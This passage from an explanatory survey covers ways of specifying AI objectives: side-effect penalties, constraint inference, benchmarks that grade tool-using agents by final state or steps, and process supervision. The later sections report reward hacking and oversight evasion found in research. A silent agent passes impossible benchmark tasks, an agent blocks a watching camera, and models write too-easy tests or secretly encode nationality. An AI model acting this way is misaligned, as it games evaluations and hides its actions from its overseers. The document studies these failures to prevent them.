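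RLSP failed when the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm gave it almost no weight and the robot walked through it. When the researchers changed the algorithm to allow for Alice having started anywhere, the robot avoided the vase, because some of those starting points would have taken her past it. But this result depends on chances to break the vase that Alice may never have had.

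The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. It learns little if it assumes too short a time. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what not to do but gets worse at inferring tasks, since someone who collects only two apples in 100 steps can't want them much.

These were proofs of concept, in which the algorithm knew how the environment worked and received a list of relevant features. Shah and colleagues also point to limits of the idea itself:

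- An inferred reward usually favors keeping the room as it is, which conflicts with any instruction to change it. They tuned $\lambda$ to balance the two.
- A robot that infers tasks may carry them out instead of the one it was given.
- People want oxygen in the air, but they did not put it there, so the method would not infer that they want it.

### Simulating the past with learned models

The sum over all possible pasts is feasible only in a tiny world. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced it with samples. Their method, Deep RLSP, learns one network that guesses which action led to a state and another that guesses the state before that action. It then repeats three steps:

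1. Simulate backward from the observed state to find what the person might have done.
2. Simulate forward from the earlier states, using the best policy for the current reward.
3. Raise the reward for features more common in the backward runs, and lower it for those more common in the forward runs.

If the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken, the forward runs break it. The backward runs start from a whole vase and leave it whole, so the method lowers the reward for a broken vase. It also learns its own features but still needs a simulator for the forward runs.

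In the earlier gridworlds, with hand-written features, Deep RLSP recovered the desired behavior wherever the exact algorithm did. In the other tests, it had to reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a few observed states. From a single state of a running two-legged robot, it learned to run forward with a score of 4,591, compared with 13,236 for the policy the state came from. A simpler method that only rewarded resembling the observed state scored 6,466. Deep RLSP also learned to balance on one leg fairly well from one state, while the simpler method produced nothing like the original behavior.

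None of the robot tests measured side effects, so the evidence on them still comes from gridworlds. The backward models were hard to train, and in the balancing test their errors limited the simulated past to ten steps, which is much shorter than the time most vases have been in place. The method also assumes that one person produced the state, whereas most rooms are the work of several people whose actions interfered with one another. The owner of an untidy room may also want it clean but be too busy to clean it.

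### Penalizing impact without examples

*Impact penalties* need no examples of either kind. They reduce the agent's reward when it changes the world more than necessary. In Krakovna and colleagues' general form, the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

where $s'$ is a *baseline*, the state to compare with, $d$ measures how far the world has moved from it, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

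Their measure is *relative reachability*. Let $R(x;y)$ be 1 if the agent can still get from state $x$ to state $y$, and 0 if it can't. The penalty is the share of all states that the agent could reach from the baseline but can no longer reach:

$$d(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

On the vase grid, breaking the vase makes the eight states in which it is whole unreachable, out of 17 in total, so $d = 8/17 \approx 0.47$. This assumes that the robot can leave the goal after reaching it, since otherwise arriving there would make nearly every state unreachable. The short route is then worth about $0.81 - 0.42\beta$ and the detour is still worth 0.66, so the robot takes the detour if $\beta$ is above 0.36. If barriers closed both side entrances to the goal, the robot would still drive through the vase if $\beta$ were below 1.91. Krakovna and colleagues want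 this distinction between avoidable and necessary side effects, because an agent should not break a vase to save time but has to break eggs to make an omelette.

The penalty is 0.47 whether the owner values the vase or wants to throw it out. Impact penalties can therefore block changes that people want, as in the battery test. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to learn which states matter most.

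The choice of baseline also causes trouble.

| Baseline | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| The starting state | Stop other people's changes, as with the sushi |
| The state if the agent had never acted | Undo its own good work |
| The state if the agent had skipped its latest action | Ignore delayed damage, unless it simulates what happens next |

In one experiment, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that was carrying it toward destruction, then undid this good work by putting the vase back. The baseline was what would have happened without the agent, and since the vase would have broken, leaving it whole counted as a departure from that baseline. Comparing each action with doing nothing for one step avoided this problem. But doing nothing is not always harmless. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so by this comparison an agent that spills coffee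 in the car has done no extra damage.

*Attainable utility preservation*, the method of Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measures goals instead of states. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards and penalizes actions that change how well it could pursue them:

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

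$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could get under auxiliary reward function $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The auxiliary reward functions can be random. An agent that breaks a vase makes every goal involving the vase harder to achieve, and the user's real goal may be one of them. In gridworld tests, such as reaching a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, five random reward functions were enough to prevent side effects.

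Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that disables its off switch becomes able to pursue almost anything. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this also discourages improvements. A strong penalty can even keep the agent from finishing its task. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal ended the run and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the net reward for success was $1-\lambda$, and agents with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also compares each action with doing nothing for one step, but it penalizes only losses.

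*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that these methods protect the agent's own options, which may differ from other people's. For example, a robot that locks a door and has the only key can still go everywhere, even though other people can't. The same paper describes work by Saisubramanian and colleagues, who learn from feedback which side effects to penalize and let the agent give up a limited amount of task performance to avoid them.

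### Learning constraints from demonstrations

Demonstrations can also tell an agent what to leave alone while a separate reward tells it what to do. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is known and look for *constraints*, which are states, actions or features that the demonstrator must avoid at any price. They choose

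$$C^* = \arg\max_C\, P(\text{routes that } C \text{ forbids}), \quad \text{with no demonstrated route forbidden}$$

$P$ is the probability of each route without constraints, again for a noisily rational person. The best explanation is the rule that excludes the most of what the person would otherwise have done. Forbidding every undemonstrated state would always score best, so the method adds one simple constraint at a time and stops when the next one reduces the KL divergence between the demonstrated and predicted routes by less than a threshold.

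On the vase grid, with a known penalty of 1 per step, 85% of the predicted routes pass through the center and at most 24% pass through any one square on the right. Given one demonstration of the left detour, the method therefore forbids the center first, which improves the fit by 1.92 and leaves only the two detours. Forbidding a square on the right improves the fit by another 0.69, well above Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, so the method forbids that square too. The preference for the left side, which earlier competed with the vase penalty, has thus become a ban on the right. A single demonstration of the right detour would prevent this mistake.

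Scobee and Sastry saw similar errors. On a nine-by-nine grid, false constraints became more common with fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold. In another experiment, they learned the reward from people crossing an empty space, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method identified the obstacle but also marked three empty squares as forbidden.

It also missed real constraints. On the nine-by-nine grid, one forbidden action was to move diagonally up and left, but the goal was to the right of the start. Hardly anyone would have made that move anyway, so its absence revealed nothing, as with the far-away vase. The method also cannot learn a rule that even one demonstration breaks. If a careful person enters the vase's square once in 100 runs, the method cannot learn to avoid that square.

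*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of reward and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, so constraint inference methods usually take the reward as known and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) tries to separate the constraints that demonstrators share from their individual preferences.

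Other recent methods extend the idea to continuous control. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, train a policy directly to respect several kinds of demonstrated constraint at once. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains a classifier to separate the expert's states from those of a learner that pursues the known reward. The classifier resembles GAIL's discriminator, but the learner has to match the expert only in what it avoids. The trained classifier then helps train a safety function for the controller.

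Many of these methods let the learner practice, so it may break the rules while it is still discovering them. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this with CF-KKT, a method that learns what actions do from safe demonstrations, then simulates small changes to the expert's actions. If a changed version would get a higher reward than the expert did, and the expert was doing as well as the rules allow, the changed version must break a rule.

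On the vase grid, the short route earns more than the detour the demonstrator took, so something on the short route must be forbidden. It must be the center, because the demonstrator visited every other square on that route. The left and right detours earn the same, so the demonstrator's choice of the left one is no evidence that the right one is forbidden.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in four simulated mazes with hidden forbidden regions. The table shows the share of time steps that a planner using the learned constraints spent in those regions. ICSDICE, an earlier method, also learned from runs that may have broken the rules. Even a planner with the true constraints sometimes entered the forbidden regions by cutting corners.

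| Maze | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | True constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Zigzag | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

In the Wide maze, a policy trained to imitate the expert did even better than CF-KKT on this measure, at 0.1%, but it reached the goal from only five of 20 starting points. The planner with CF-KKT's constraints reached it from about 18. On five simulated walking and running robots, CF-KKT produced 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE. One four-legged robot still broke its rule about 15 times in 1,000 steps, down from 82 with ICSDICE.

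The method assumes that the demonstrator does as well as the rules allow. If the demonstrator takes a long way around out of habit, the method will treat a harmless shortcut as forbidden. It also requires a known reward, and its simulations become less reliable further from the demonstrations. If breaking a vase would never have earned the demonstrator extra reward, the simulations provide no evidence that breaking it is forbidden.

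## Should agents that use software tools be judged by the final state or by their steps?

Software makes it easy to compare the two forms of specification, because a database records its state exactly and a log can record every action. A language-model agent that books flights or edits customer records works through *tool calls*, which are requests to a program to look up or change data. A developer can test such an agent by comparing the final database with the correct one, or the agent's calls with a reference sequence.

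### Three ways to refund a kettle

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a $40 kettle, and the reference sequence is to find the customer, open the order and issue the refund. All three runs below leave the database in the same state.

| Run | Tool calls | Same final database? | Same calls as the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Find customer, open order, refund | Yes | Yes |
| Reordered | Open order, find customer, refund | Yes | No |
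| Intrusive | Find customer, open order, open another customer's file, refund | Yes | No |

The reordered run is as good as the reference, but the intrusive run breached someone's privacy. Comparing final states would accept both runs, and comparing tool calls with the reference would reject both.

Partial credit for similar calls can make matters worse. Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis (2025), in *CORE*, use a similarity score based on edit distance:

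$$1-\frac{2L}{m+n+L}$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the two sequences, and $L$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The reordered run needs two substitutions to match this single reference and scores 0.5. The intrusive run needs one deletion and scores 0.75, a higher score even though it breaches privacy.

If the database keeps a log of who opened which file, and the test includes that log in the state, the final states do differ. This works like recording the guard's direction in the ring of rooms, but whoever writes the test has to think of including the log.

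### A target state made from a demonstration

In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the best-known benchmark of this kind, the agent talks to a customer played by another language model and has to follow a company's written policy. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each annotated with the calls that should change the database. Carrying out those calls produces the target database, and a program checks whether the agent's final database is identical. The annotated calls are a demonstration, but the check uses only the final state they produce, so the agent can make any lookups in any order.

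The agent's messages also count. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items but can't do both, and asks how much each option would save. To pass, the agent must register the right return and mention both $54.04 and $41.64.

This method requires each task to have one correct outcome. If the customer's instructions left out the payment method, for example, two good runs could leave the database in different states. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until they were sure that only one outcome fit them.

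The τ-bench paper also acknowledges that an agent can pass and still break the policy, for example by registering a return without first asking the customer to confirm it. τ-bench can check individual tool calls too, but according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), most tasks leave those checks out of the main score.

A mistake in the annotated calls becomes a mistake in the target state. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* explains that some answer keys require cancelling flights that the policy forbids the agent to cancel. An agent that followed the policy would fail those tasks.

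### An agent that does nothing

Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow to be changed. The agent should refuse, so the target database is the same as the starting one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that an agent returning empty responses passes all of these tasks. Such tasks make up 38% of the airline set (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail set. The do-nothing agent therefore scored higher on airline tasks than an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35% in 2024.

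A well-reasoned refusal and silence leave the database in the same state. To distinguish them, a test has to check what the agent did along the way, such as whether it looked up the ticket or explained the rule to the customer. An agent trained on the final state alone could learn to exploit the score by staying silent whenever a request looked difficult.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that a final-state test accept every state a successful run could produce, check the records that should stay the same as well as those that should change, and use targets too complex to reach by trivial changes. They also found that some tests score agents too low. In OSWorld, a benchmark for operating a computer, website changes since its release had broken the checks for 13 of 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score across the 46 tasks by 28 percentage points.

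Evidence of a step can also mislead. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. One of its checks searched the database log for a "sleep" command, as a sign that the agent had made the database pause. The command could appear in the log without running, which inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

### Tests for unwanted changes

AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, has agents write programs that operate simulated everyday apps. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 750 tasks across nine apps and grades agents by testing the final state. These tests check whether the task is complete and whether anything changed that shouldn't have. An agent that pays the right friend but also deletes an old message would fail.

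*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) judges agents by the changes they make to copies of four workplace services, including Slack and Google Calendar. A program compares the database before and after a run and lists every record that the agent added, deleted or changed. Each change must match one that the task's author expected or involve only details marked as irrelevant, such as the time of the last update. Any other change reduces the task's score to zero, even if the agent met most of the requirements.

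The default here is to change only what the task requires, which is very hard to make precise for a household robot. It works better here because nobody else is using the copy of the database, so the agent made every change, and because the author can list the acceptable changes.

Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench would miss changes to unrelated records. This conflicts with Yao and colleagues' own description of the benchmark, which requires the whole final database to be identical to the target. An extra change therefore also fails the task, though the score doesn't show which change caused the failure.

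The intrusive refund would still pass all of these tests unless the database logged the lookup, because reading a file changes nothing. A run in which the agent deleted a record and then restored it exactly would also pass.

*ToolSandbox* (2024), a benchmark from Apple, handles such cases by checking the agent's steps as well as the final state. Each task has *milestones*, which are events that must happen, and *minefields*, which are events that must not. Some milestones have to come before others, but the agent can otherwise reach them by any route. If a minefield event occurs, the run scores zero. For the kettle, the milestone would be a $40 refund on the right order, and opening another customer's file would be a minefield. This would correctly pass the reference and reordered runs and fail the intrusive one.

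### Scores in 2026

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released a corrected version in March 2026. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* reports that text agents that reason before answering reach about 85% on the benchmark's customer-service tasks. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* (2026), which mainly compares the companies that run the models, had a top score of 80.0% on airline tasks on November 20.

Agents do much worse on a newer banking domain, where they have to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The best success rate was 25.5% when Sierra introduced the domain in March. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026) reports a later best of 37.4%, by GPT-5.5, which passed all four attempts at a task 20.6% of the time. If every task were equally hard, that second figure would be about 2% ($0.374^4$), so GPT-5.5 must handle some tasks reliably and fail most of the others nearly every time.

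The final state reveals more about the steps in this domain than in the refund example. One customer disputes a transaction and asks for a higher credit limit. The policies for these requests interact, so handling them in the wrong order leaves the database in the wrong state. A common error was to do everything expected and then add something nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card.

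On Agent-Diff, the best of nine models, DeepSeek-v3.2, passed 76% of tasks with no unexplained changes, and the weakest passed 29%. The agents had to work out how to use the services without documentation. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) introduces a later Microsoft benchmark that also tests the final state, grading the records and side effects an agent leaves behind over twenty consecutive runs.

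### What the steps add

CORE represents each task as a small state machine that defines which calls are permitted at each point, much like the reward machines that track whether a robot has visited the coffee machine. Any call that isn't permitted at that point, such as a bank transfer before the customer has authorized it, counts as harmful. CORE drops permitted calls that change nothing, then compares the remaining calls with every valid path and keeps the best match.

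In the refund example, the reference and reordered runs both reduce to the refund alone and score 1. The intrusive run keeps its forbidden lookup, which counts as one harmful call, and scores 0.5. Allowing several valid paths corrects the wrong ranking that a single reference produced.

Michelakis and colleagues tested eight fairly small models in simulated settings such as a farm, a smart home and a legal department. The table shows two pairs of models with nearly equal scores on a final-state test.

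| Model | Right final state | Calls per task | Harmful calls per task | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 79.8% | 4.3 | 1.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 4.4 | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2% | 11.3 | 5.71 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.3% | 1.9 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

Of the last two models, the larger makes many calls, about half of them forbidden, while the smaller often stops early. The smaller model has the higher path score, so judging steps can favor an agent that does very little, as τ-bench's airline tasks do. A second version of the score, which gives more weight to the order of the calls, ranks the smaller model last.

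The gap was widest on the legal tasks, where every run reached the right final state but the average path score was 0.41. One prompt asked the agent to check whether a rule was in the terms of service and, if it was, to enforce it. Some runs enforced the rule without checking, and the database still came out right because the rule was there. A final-state test could catch this mistake by running the same prompt on a copy of the terms without the rule, where enforcing it would produce the wrong database. Changing the starting state wouldn't reveal the intrusive lookup, which never affects the final state.

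Steps also matter because a run can be interrupted. An agent that sends money to the wrong account and then reverses the transfer ends with the right balances, but if the connection fails between the two calls, the money stays in the wrong account.

*TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) scores an agent's steps as well as its final answer to help diagnose failures. It checks whether the agent chose the right tools, gave them the right inputs and called them in a workable order. A developer can then see, for example, that an agent keeps confusing two similar tools, which a failed final state wouldn't show.

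To judge agents by their steps, Michelakis and colleagues had to supply a manually checked state machine for every prompt, and an agent that finds a good route nobody listed will lose points. It makes more sense to specify the steps that matter in themselves, such as asking for confirmation or staying out of private files, and to judge everything else by the result.

### When there is no database to compare

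Final-state tests also take work to prepare. AppWorld took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code to build, according to figures cited in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at PayPal, replaced the database with a language model. The task writer specifies the starting facts, the customer's goal, and the expected final state and behavior. Other models play the customer and the tools. After each tool call, a *state tracker* reads the whole run so far and infers what the database would now contain. At the end, a judge compares the inferred state and the conversation with the expected state and behavior.

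| Possible error | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| A simulated tool invents information | 1.33% |
| The simulated customer invents information | 0.67% |
| The inferred state is wrong after a tool call | 8% of 50 sampled cases |
| Two human experts and the judge don't all agree on whether the agent reached the goal | 17.3% |

The paper's abstract reports agreement above 90% between people and the judge, but agreement was 94.7% on invented information and only 82.7% on reaching the goal. Some of the disagreements may have been between the two experts, so the judge's own error rate on reaching the goal could be lower than 17.3%. The first two rates in the table also come from a model acting as judge. They are only rough estimates because they are smaller than the 5.3% rate at which it disagreed with the experts on invented information.

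The scores also depend on which model acts as judge. When Chuang and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scores of all five agents they compared fell by 5 to 12 points, but the agents' order stayed the same. The method therefore seems better for ranking agents than for measuring how often an agent succeeds.

They also used the judge to select training data. A smaller model trained to copy GPT-5's successful runs improved from 65.6% to 77.3% on new tasks, but training it on its own successful runs raised it only to 67.1%. In both cases the model learned from the steps in the runs, but the judge had selected those runs largely by their results.

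### Supervising the process during training

A training signal changes what an agent learns to do, whereas a test only measures it. In 2022, the research nonprofit Ought argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* that developers should train AI systems on their steps. It wanted to divide long tasks into parts that a person can understand, then train AI on each part using human demonstrations or feedback. For instance, to find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system might clarify the question, search for studies, discard those with a high risk of bias and summarize the rest. A person can judge each step without knowing whether the supplements eventually work.

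Ought gives two reasons against training on outcomes. For many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, the outcome arrives too late to train on. When an outcome measure is available, a sufficiently capable system will eventually find ways to game it.

Ought concedes that training a whole system on its final results will almost always do better on any single measure. This gives developers a reason to abandon separate, understandable parts, and earlier vision and language systems moved in that direction.

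In a reply to the post, Vendrov doubted that complex process-based systems would be easier to understand than systems optimized for an outcome. Knowing the outcome and the environment a system was optimized for, Vendrov would expect to predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of handwritten code. Vendrov also thought it should be easier to generate inputs that make the trained system fail, and then to guard against them. On this view, people might better spend their limited time specifying the outcome.

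The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin partly supports each side. An observer who knew only that training rewarded the coin would have predicted the wrong behavior, while one who also knew that the coin had always been at the right-hand end could have predicted the mistake, but only by noticing that this detail of the training environment mattered. Vendrov's comparison with handwritten code is also weaker if the parts are trained models with narrow, easily checked tasks, as Ought proposed.

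### Approval without credit for later results

A more exact version of process supervision appeared in 2025. *Thoughts on process based supervision*, a forum post about Ought's idea, notes that it is now also called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of crediting an action with all the discounted rewards that follow it, MONA counts only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

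$$r_t + A(s_t,a_t)$$

The approval $A$ is the overseer's advance judgment of how useful the action will be. The agent can therefore learn to take steps that help later, but only if the overseer can see why they should.

Farquhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MONA* on three tasks where an early action can set up a later cheat. In one, a gridworld agent is supposed to push a single box into a hole while a camera watches. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in more boxes for more reward. Suppose each box in the hole gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. Pushing one box in right away is worth 1, while blocking the camera and then pushing in two is worth $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$, so ordinary training favors blocking. Under MONA, the blocking move gets no reward by itself, and an overseer who sees no good reason for it won't approve it.

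The other two tasks used language models. In one, the model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded when the program passed them. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were too easy. In the other, the model had to pass on information about a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan, with a reward based on biased past decisions. Ordinary training taught it to secretly encode the nationality in the text it passed on. MONA prevented the cheating in all three tasks.

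An overseer of the refund agent could likewise approve of asking the customer to confirm and disapprove of opening another customer's file, though neither changes the final database. Because this method relies on the overseer's foresight, the agent won't learn a good first step that looks pointless to the overseer. It can also still cheat within a single step if the overseer doesn't notice. The overseer has to judge each step before knowing the result. If they waited to see whether the refund went through and then approved the steps that led to it, the agent would again be learning from the outcome.
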